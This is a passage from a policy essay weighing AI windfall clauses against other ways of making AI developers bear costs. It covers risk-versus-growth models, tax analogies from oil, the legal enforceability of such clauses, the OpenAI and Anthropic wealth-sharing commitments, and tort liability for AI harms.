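The 2.2% is an average, and some firms kept far more. Nordhaus also had to treat productivity growth in general as the result of innovation, although some of it comes from public research or from workers getting better at their jobs. Profits from innovation are also hard to separate from profits due to luck or market power.

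A firm in the top bracket of the windfall clause would almost have to be an exception, keeping much more than 2% of the value it created. If it earned 10% of GWP and that were only 2% of the value it created, the total value would be five times GWP. That could happen only if output statistics missed most of the benefits.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compare the cost of all research with all the growth that follows. They imagine that the United States stops research and development for one year and then resumes with the same projects. It saves the 2.7% of output that it usually spends on research, but every later year is 1.8% poorer than it would have been. With future losses discounted at 5% a year:

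benefit per dollar of research = (1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% = 13.3

This estimate counts failed projects as well as successful ones, and leaves out profits that a firm merely takes from its rivals, because those don't raise total output. But it attributes all growth to research, and many new ideas are useless until someone builds new machines. Including the cost of that equipment lowers the benefit to between $4 and $5.30 per dollar spent. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure, and think that counting health gains or correcting errors in measured inflation could raise it to $10 or $20.

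These are averages, and a windfall clause would affect only the last few projects a developer is deciding whether to fund. For an extra dollar of research, the estimates range from $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how quickly returns diminish and how much current discoveries help later researchers.

If AGI resembles past innovations, its developers have too little reason to build it, but very few past innovations could have killed everyone. Suppose AI developers spend another $100 billion on research that returns $5 per dollar, for a net gain of $400 billion. At $10 million per life, an added extinction risk of 0.012%, or about one in 8,500, would cancel that gain even if we counted only American lives.

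### Growth against survival

That comparison treats every dollar of benefit as equally valuable. AGI might make people so rich that further dollars hardly matter to them, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a model to take account of this. (This is Charles Jones, who also wrote the paper on safety spending, and not Benjamin Jones, who worked with Summers.)

In the simplest version, running an advanced AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans appear to value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to continue.

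As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for another 10% increase in consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling.

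The two values lead to very different decisions:

- At γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold if they survive, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
- At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

In Jones's example, if the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

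In a second version of the model, all the danger comes when people first use the AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each benefit. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What AI brings if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
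| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon get close to the ceiling on wellbeing. Longer lives add years of life, the same thing extinction takes away, and their value has no such ceiling. After discounting, the lower death rate in the model effectively raises the years people can look forward to from 50 to 67. A 25% chance of losing all 67 brings the average back to about 50, so people would accept a risk of about 25% for the longer lives alone.

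AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk are 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These risks are mostly too high to accept for gains in consumption alone when γ is 2 or 3, but well within the acceptable limit if AI also doubles life expectancy. Whether slower AI would be a loss therefore depends on how much AI would improve medicine as well as on how safe it would be.

The acceptable risk of extinction also depends on how much people care about later generations. Caring more about them lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also lengthens lives, caring more about these generations can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because they would live longer too. The 90% figure assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would reject this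 assumption, and that it may be better to wait if the risk can be reduced in the meantime.

The model also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few shareholders, almost everyone else would bear the risk and gain very little. At γ = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much, so distributing the windfall well could make the same growth far more valuable. A windfall clause might delay AGI a little and still leave people better off when it arrived.

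### Would good investments stop paying?

Larks, who criticised the clause as a tool against external costs, also thought it would make worthwhile investments unprofitable. In the discussion of *FHI Report*, Larks gave the example of a fairly risky project that returns 20% a year before tax. A 25% corporate tax takes 5 percentage points of this and a 50% windfall clause takes another 10, which leaves 5%. That is almost certainly less than the firm's cost of capital, so the firm drops the project and society loses the benefits.

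The arithmetic is right if the firm can't deduct the donation from its taxable profit. But in the illustrative schedule, the 50% rate applies only to profit above 10% of GWP, or $11.8 trillion a year at 2025 world output. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine that any firm will ever earn so much. The next table repeats the calculation for a project whose profits fall entirely within one bracket.

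| The firm's profit, as a share of GWP | Clause rate | Return if the donation is not deductible | Return if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |

A firm in the 20% bracket would keep a return of 11% or 12%, slightly above the 10% that O'Keefe and colleagues used as the cost of capital for software firms. The project would still be worth funding, but one that returned 17% before tax might not be.

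But the schedule is less reassuring for an investor who is betting on the windfall itself. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on research for a 2.4% chance of a single year's profit of $5 trillion. On average it gets back $120 billion. The clause takes $774 billion of the profit, which lowers the average to $101.4 billion. The expected gain falls from $20 billion to $1.4 billion, before any corporate tax and without the 50% rate ever applying. The loss is so large because the clause takes a share of the profit without refunding any of the research spending.

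This weakens the 2020 report's main reply, that windfall profits make up too little of a firm's present value to affect its decisions. Windfall profits may be most of the present value of a developer that investors value chiefly for its chance of building AGI. A firm would still make a bet with a much larger expected gain, which supports the report's other reply, that the rewards in a windfall world are already large enough.

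O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that firms will sign only if the clause is largely in their own interest. Larks answered that a firm might sign while the promise cost it little and later find its incentives badly weakened. A chief executive might also sign for good publicity, at the firm's expense.

Larks thinks paying in shares instead of cash would not help much. A firm that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of new shares, so existing owners lose about the same either way. Exempting later investors from the clause would protect new investment, but it would also let firms avoid most of the obligation. Three founders could sign, raise money for years by selling exempt shares, and end up with a clause that covered about 1% of the company.

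O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent and called this "a real cost". He thought the clause's benefits probably outweighed this, and that firms' obligations should be set with both in mind. He also suggested that executives and engineers might care a lot about being first to build AGI. Such people would carry on for less money, but the investors who pay for their computers might not.

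### The case against taxing capital

Larks's broader objection draws on a result that the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd reached separately in the 1980s. In their models, the best long-run tax rate on capital is zero. Judd found that this holds even if the government wants to move income from the owners of capital to workers, because a tax that discourages saving leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages.

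One common explanation is that a tax on capital compounds. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a tax takes half of that. The saver has 21% less after 10 years than without the tax, and 70% less after 50 years. A steady tax on capital therefore works like a tax on future spending that rises the longer the saver waits.

*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) shows that a zero long-run tax on capital does not follow from the models that Chamley and Judd used. In Judd's main model, the best long-run tax is positive and large if savers respond only weakly to a higher return. Such savers save more when they expect higher taxes later, to protect their future income. The extra capital raises wages for a long time before the higher taxes reduce the capital stock, so the government's best policy is a tax that rises over time.

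If savers respond strongly, the best tax does fall to zero, but this may take centuries. Straub and Werning also reject the claim that compounding is a firm reason against taxing capital for ever. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) traces Judd's result to an unstated assumption about how saving responds to tax.

So the theory doesn't show that a charge on capital must do harm, or that a windfall clause would be harmless. Judd's model describes ordinary savings in competitive markets, without monopoly profits or danger to bystanders. Much of a windfall might be rent, meaning profit beyond what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile, and a charge on pure rent doesn't discourage investment. But O'Keefe acknowledged that the clause does not necessarily target rents. In the example of the $100 billion bet, a $5 trillion profit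 looks like rent once the developer has earned it, but investors needed almost all of it to make up for the likely loss.

### Lessons from oil and gas

Governments have often taxed windfalls from oil, and the results depended heavily on what exactly they taxed. The American crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 was, despite its name, a tax on the price of each barrel. Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006) explains that producers paid between 22.5% and 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price. In 1980, when oil sold for about $32.37, a large company that pumped ordinary oil from an old field had a base price of $12.81. It owed 70% of the difference, or $13.69, and kept $18.68. It then had little reason to pump an extra barrel that cost $20, even though buyers would have paid $32 for it. (A cap on the tax, at 90% of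 net income from the oil, gave some protection to the costliest fields.)

Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured the effect using records of individual wells in California. Because the tax treated similar wells differently, she could compare their output in the same month and rule out changes that affected all of them. When the after-tax price fell by 10%, output fell by about 3% to 4%. Few wells shut down, and most of the loss came from wells that pumped more slowly. Rao regards this as an upper limit on the effect of a permanent tax, since producers who expect a tax to end can leave oil in the ground until then.

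The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax cut national oil production by between 1.2% and 8%. The tax raised $80 billion in gross revenue instead of the $393 billion the government had projected. Oil prices fell, and Congress repealed the tax in 1988, when it was bringing in little or nothing.

Like the levy on the robot factory's profit, a true profit tax would have had little effect on output in the short run. The Congressional Research Service warns that in the long run a profit tax lowers the return on capital, so less capital flows into the industry. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that oil companies accept the risk of bad years because they hope for good ones, and that taxing only the good years removes the reason to take that risk.

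Norway avoids much of this problem by sharing companies' losses as well as their profits. It taxes petroleum profits at 78%, of which a special tax accounts for about 56 points. Since 2022, companies have deducted their investments from the special tax immediately, and the state pays them the tax value of any loss. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a field that brings in $150 million. Under the special tax alone, the state in effect pays $56 million of the cost and takes $84 million of the income. The company gains $22 million on its $44 million share of the cost, a 50% return, the same as it would have earned with no tax.

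Under a 20% levy with no relief for the cost, the same company would pay $30 million and gain $20 million on its $100 million investment. The levy collects slightly more than Norway's special tax, which nets $28 million here, but it cuts the company's return from 50% to 20%. The windfall clause resembles this levy if a developer's spending comes years before the windfall.

Companies may also invest less if they don't trust the government to keep a tax's terms. Britain introduced its Energy Profits Levy in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The levy began at 25%, on top of the 40% that North Sea producers already paid, and later increases brought the total to 78%, the same as in Norway. The government first said the levy would end by 2025, then extended it several times, to March 2030. It gave generous relief for new investment at first and later withdrew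 most of it. Companies could not deduct losses from before the levy began or the cost of dismantling old platforms. Producers blame the levy for falling investment, but British fields are old and their output has been declining since about 2000, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the levy caused.

### From oil to AI

A windfall clause is a charge on profit, so it would probably not make a developer withhold an AI system it had already built. The American oil tax is a poor guide because it reduced what producers earned on each barrel. The clause also wouldn't surprise companies as Britain's tax did, because a signatory knows the schedule from the start. But this also lets investors take the charge into account before they commit their money.

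The closest parallel to AI research is exploration for new oil, but Rao's estimates cover only how producers ran existing wells. We therefore have no figure from the oil industry for how much research a windfall clause would prevent, although Norway's system shows that a high rate need not prevent much if the state also bears its share of the costs.

Oil companies also can't take an oilfield to another country, whereas an investor can easily move money from a signatory to a rival that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives. Moving the money would hurt the signatory more than it hurt innovation. If a clause led one developer to cancel $10 billion of research that returned $5 per dollar, society would lose $40 billion. If a rival then did the same research, society would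 lose very little, but it would face the same danger as before.

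## Would the leading developers sign, and could they be made to pay?

A windfall clause works only if developers want to sign it while their profits are small and can be held to it once those profits are enormous.

### Why a firm might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think signing could win goodwill for a firm, help it recruit and protect it from hostile politics. Some studies have found that companies with a record of social responsibility do better financially, though this may partly be because successful companies have more to give away. On recruitment, staff protests at Google and Microsoft over controversial uses of AI suggest that many researchers care what their employer does. One study cited in the 2020 report found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Even a much smaller saving would matter to a developer with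 a large payroll.

The political argument is that governments may be slower to tax or seize a company that has already promised to share its gains. Other countries that expected a share of the money would also object if the host country nationalised the firm. There is a precedent in Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

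A firm would enjoy all these benefits from the day it signed, and would pay only years later, if ever. But one benefit that O'Keefe and colleagues list, a lower risk of adverse regulation, could harm the public, because some of that regulation might have charged the firm for the harm it does. They also consider moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing a good deed. They still think the clause is worth having, provided that governments and the public keep up their pressure on signatories.

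### The front-runner has the most to lose

A firm might worry that signing would look like a boast about how large it expects to become. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that signing is evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall, because managers owe duties to their shareholders and so should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. This may reassure a nervous signatory, but it also implies that the clause will tend to attract the firms least likely to earn a windfall.

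Suppose eleven developers are considering the clause, and any winner would owe $488 billion a year under it, starting in 20 years. Ten of them each have a 1% chance of winning, and the eleventh has a 20% chance. Signing costs each of the ten about $8 billion in present value and the front-runner $160 billion, by the method used earlier to price the promise. If goodwill and easier recruitment are worth $10 billion to each developer, the ten sign and the front-runner refuses. The clause then covers ten of the eleven firms, but the front-runner is twice as likely to earn a windfall as the ten signatories combined.

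Fear that a government will take the money could change this, because that fear grows with the windfall. The firm in the 2020 example would give away just under 10% of its profit. If signing made a government 20 percentage points less likely to take half of that profit, the firm would gain by signing however likely the windfall was. Nobody knows whether a promise could shift politics that much. A firm could also wait until political pressure was strong, then promise just enough to relieve it.

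### Competition for capital

If investors prefer developers that haven't signed, the more public-spirited ones may run short of money and lose the race. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to prevent this by paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of later investors.

Larks replied that ranking ahead of other claimants matters in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt firm has no windfall to share. If the clause gives away a certain amount of a firm's future cash, financial engineering can't recover it.

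Larks is right about the total, but the form of payment can still affect which projects investors are willing to fund. In the earlier example, a developer spends $100 billion on research for a 2.4% chance of a $5 trillion profit. Its expected gain is $20 billion without a clause, and $1.4 billion if it owes $774 billion of the profit in cash. Suppose instead that the distributor already owns 15.5% of the developer's shares, equal to the share of the profit owed in cash, and that the developer raises the $100 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. The distributor's stake shrinks along with everyone else's, so it bears part of the research cost. The other owners keep $16.9 billion of the expected gain, and the project is still attractive.

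The distributor does much worse. Its expected gain falls from $18.6 billion to $3.1 billion, so it loses exactly what the other owners save.

O'Keefe later told Larks that the best option was probably to issue shares that ranked behind all the others and were worth very little at the time of signing, and to hold them in trust. The owners would then give up the value while the firm was still small, and every later investor would know about the arrangement before buying in.

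### Could directors legally sign?

Directors of an American company have to act in its best interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Courts there give managers wide freedom over business decisions, including gifts, but appear to require that gifts be reasonable. They use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the judge approved a settlement that included donations to a museum. The two sides' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

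A windfall payment could easily exceed 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead look at the expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with share options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that didn't make the original grant excessive.

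This defence suits a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but it is weaker for a front-runner, whose shareholders could argue that the directors knowingly gave away hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies with a public purpose written into their charters have more room to sign. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. OpenAI's business adopted the same legal form, the public benefit corporation, in 2025.

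Rivals might run into trouble with competition law if they negotiate the clause together, as they would have to if it took effect only once all of them had signed. An agreement to give money away is not obviously a problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American firms belonged to an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity. The Federal Trade Commission has acknowledged that joint social projects can be valuable without harming competition. But rivals that agree to produce less, or to develop new products more slowly, face much greater legal risk. If developers promoted the clause as a way to slow the race, they might have to explain why it wasn't an agreement to compete less.

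### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory could try to record its windfall in a sister company that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries. The firm also couldn't avoid the windfall payment by first paying out its cash as dividends, because the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's liabilities, which would include a binding windfall payment.

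Selling the technology is a more serious loophole. In the 2020 report's example, a firm owns AI whose profits would go one third to its shareholders and two thirds to the distributor. If the firm sells the AI to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit, so two thirds of it also goes to the distributor. The shareholders therefore lose if the firm accepts less than the AI's full value.

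The argument assumes that the clause would take the same fraction of the sale price as of the later profits, but under the illustrative schedule it often wouldn't. Suppose a signatory has a system whose future profits are worth $1 trillion today, and expects to owe $100 billion of that under the clause. If it sells the system for $1 trillion and the whole price counts as profit, it owes only 1% of the amount above $118 billion, or $8.8 billion. The sale saves its owners about $91 billion, and the buyer owes nothing on the later profits.

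The contract could forbid a sale unless the buyer also signs, but the distributor might struggle to enforce this. Under English law, for example, the usual remedy for breaking a contract is damages, meaning money to make up for the other side's loss. A court has discretion to order the firm to do what it promised (specific performance), but it will generally refuse if damages would be adequate or if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise. It also won't make the firm break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A windfall clause looks very much like a promise to give money away, and an innocent buyer might own the technology by the time the case reached court.

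A developer interested only in money would break this contract, because it would expect to owe less in damages than the promise costs. The damages would depend on how likely the judge thought the windfall was. Suppose a developer privately sees a 20% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in six years. The promise costs it $606 billion today. If it breaks the contract and the judge puts the chance at 1%, the same method gives damages of about $30 billion. If the judge dismisses the windfall as speculation, the distributor gets nothing. The distributor would also have to prove its case with technical evidence that the developer holds and would want to keep secret.

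Better drafting could make the promise easier to enforce. The distributor could give the developer something of value in return, and both sides could agree to let a panel of experts estimate any loss. Paying in shares may also help, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a firm to hand them over. But the developer would want sceptics on the panel, and a judge might strike out, as a penalty, a term designed to produce enormous damages. Other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

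These problems are worst before the windfall arrives. Once the profit is in the accounts, the distributor can calculate what the firm owes and sue for it.

By then, however, the distributor would be suing one of the most powerful organisations in the world, with a yearly profit of more than $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such a firm might defeat any legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, having the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and granting the distributor access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. But the last two safeguards are further promises by the same firm, and the distributor might have to sue to enforce them too. They also suggest giving the distributor a stake in the firm. A distributor that already owns shares is in a stronger position,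 because the firm would have to take them away instead of just failing to pay.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The two companies have made or discussed several promises to share their wealth, but none commits a developer to pay more if it does more harm.

| Promise | Is it binding? | What triggers it? | Who controls the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns (2019) | It was part of investors' terms until OpenAI removed it in 2025 | An investor's return reaching the cap | OpenAI's non-profit |
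| The OpenAI Foundation's shares (2025) | Yes, the Foundation owns them | Nothing more for the main stake; a very large rise in the share price for extra shares | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund (2026) | Only in part, because Anthropic owns the fund | Nothing more for the first 5%; rises in the share price and a board decision for the rest | Anthropic's board, for now |
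| Pledges by Anthropic's founders | Unclear | The founders' own decisions to give | The founders, until they give |
| OpenAI shares for a public wealth fund (under discussion in 2026) | No | A deal with the American government | Not settled |

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a non-profit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the cap as a precedent for their clause. (OpenAI helped fund their report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address.) The cap was in one respect much stricter than the clause, because it took every dollar above the limit, while the clause's top rate is 50%.

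The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation also got the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Investors had a strong bargaining position in the negotiations. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading a planned investment of up to $40 billion, could have cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. There is therefore some basis for the fear that limiting profit will drive investors away.

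The exchange improved the non-profit's position in an ordinary success but worsened it in a windfall. Suppose that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion, and that investors would have received everything up to that amount. (This figure is only for illustration.)

| Value of OpenAI | Non-profit's part under the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
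| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the non-profit is worse off than under the cap at any value above about $1.35 trillion, leaving aside its right to extra shares. OpenAI thus gave up most of the cap's protection in the case a windfall clause is meant for.

The Foundation's stake is more secure than the cap was, because the Foundation already owns the shares and doesn't need a court to make the company pay. It also appoints the company's directors. But at the time of the restructuring the two boards had almost the same members, so largely the same people oversaw both the charity's money and the business that produced it.

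### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*, shortly before it filed to go public. It committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

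Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the listing documents, which set out more of the terms. By 26 October, Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google made a much smaller commitment before its own listing in 2004, when it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. It followed through a year later.

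Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The next milestones would be about $125, $187 and $280. To pass one, the shares must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones. The fund could then own about 14% of the company if the board added the full amount every time and issued no other shares.

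These additions resemble a windfall function because the fund's fraction grows with the company's success. But Anthropic's board can decline any of them. It also controls the first 5%, because the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary. Until the board approves a different arrangement, it decides who receives money from the fund, and the shares can be sold or given away. Other shareholders give up nothing until money or shares leave the group. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance. The commitment would be much firmer if the fund had an independent board with a legal duty to spend the money.

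For now, much depends on who chooses Anthropic's directors. Zinner explains that a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic points out in its account of the trust that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so the people the fund might help have no say. Someone who lost her job to AI, for example, couldn't sue the board for leaving the fund unspent.

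### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. About half of the staff have pledged shares too, and the company matches their donations, at a cost of $541 million in 2025. Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including the new fund, so the pledges and matching make up about 15%, worth around $200 billion at the offer price.

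When Fortune (2026) reported the founders' pledges in January, it put each founder's wealth at an estimated $3.7 billion, so the sums are much larger now. Anthropic has said that the founders made the promise when they started the company, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could enforce it. Founders Pledge, a charity, binds entrepreneurs by contract to donate part of what they earn from selling their shares, whereas the Giving Pledge for billionaires is only a moral commitment.

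The founders can keep their pledge without losing control of Anthropic, because their special share carries votes but no claim on profits. The pledge may still make founders more cautious if they care about other people, because they will keep only a fifth of the value that a risky but profitable plan adds to their shares. But if they choose where the other four fifths go, Larks's worry about chief executives who direct donations applies to them too.

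### OpenAI's talks with the government

OpenAI has considered giving the US government between 1% and 5% of the company to start a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). The talks were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies.

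A national fund would pay nothing to people abroad, such as the girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues used as an example in arguing for sharing the benefits of AI. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company it has to regulate.

### Pledges under political pressure

The selection problem has proved less absolute than the example of the eleven developers suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, are giving or offering shares even though a windfall looks much closer than it did in 2020. Politics is probably part of the reason. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) links Anthropic's listing to increasingly negative public reactions to AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that both companies call sharing their wealth imperative to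 address the disruption AI could bring to people's work.

But the terms are what one would expect from firms with a real chance of a windfall. Anthropic's board still controls the shares it contributed and is free to decide on the additions that would matter most if the company became vastly more valuable. OpenAI replaced a cap that would have taken almost all of an extreme windfall with a stake that takes about a quarter.

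Both companies' share funds improve on the clause's timing, since they could pay people before any windfall arrives. Anthropic's $70 billion would be enough for a one-time payment of $10,000 to each of seven million displaced workers. But a fund's shares can lose value when people need the money most. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster and the share price halved, the fund would have half as much to give the victims.

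## Which policies charge developers for the harm itself?

None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's promises would cost them more if their systems did more harm. Public policy could make developers pay more for greater harm. Courts can make a developer pay for damage after it happens, and governments can charge for a risk in advance or tax something that tends to accompany that risk. Governments can also forbid the most dangerous choices.

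### Liability with and without fault

Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that courts should add the development of the most advanced AI to the list.

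His main reason is that a negligence case usually examines how someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. Standard tests may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

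Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that negligence law can already cover the decision to release a dangerous product. A drug company, for example, can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that a jury would excuse a developer for being unable to predict or prevent what its model did. He also prefers negligence law because AI benefits people who don't pay for it. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a useful system.

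Weil expects strict liability to slow AI only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, because customers who gain from AI could cover the cost of liability through higher prices. This argument doesn't apply to spillover benefits, which go to people who don't pay for them.

Carelessness can be hard to prove when the developer holds most of the evidence and employs most of the experts. Ramakrishnan suggests allowing juries to infer that the developer was negligent when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on its chatbot. One complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Such cases can make a firm's conduct public, and Ramakrishnan cites research that found reputational damage deters companies more than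 the money they lose in court.

Strict liability would spare victims much of this work, but it would also compensate many people whose health insurance already covers their injuries. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that consumers would pay for this duplicate coverage through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if the rule reduced accidents. Neither rule would help someone who loses her job to AI, because courts don't generally treat lawful competition as an injury.

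Liability of either kind also gives developers a reason not to look for danger. If a firm's tests reveal a risk, a victim's lawyer can use them to show that the firm knew about it. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer might even choose a riskier way of releasing a model because it leaves less evidence. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer's records may show who used it for a cyberattack, but if anyone can download the model, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Legislators could increase the damages for firms that failed to investigate, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would fully solve the problem.

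### When the harm exceeds what the firm is worth

Both rules fail when a firm is judgement-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm:

- The expected harm to other people is 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion.
- The firm's own expected loss is 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

The firm's expected loss is $10 billion, one hundredth of the expected cost. Its expected loss would be the same if the disaster were ten times as large, so liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

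Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a firm can avoid paying damages by taking enough care. He gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the developer's options and the consequences of each under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Firm's expected loss | Firm's total cost |
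|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic programme because that minimises the firm's own total cost.

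Now suppose that the firm is liable only for negligence, and that courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care. The firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic programme. It therefore chooses the advanced one, as Ramakrishnan's argument implies. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the firm has to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would rather pay for the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. In this example, a negligence rule can improve the firm's choice but can't get it to take the best precaution.

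Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has already caused a disaster might race even faster towards AGI if it expects to lose everything in court. A second disaster would cost it nothing more, while a risky new project might earn enough to save it.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to get around the judgement-proof problem with punitive damages. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse, the court would also charge the firm for the larger risk.

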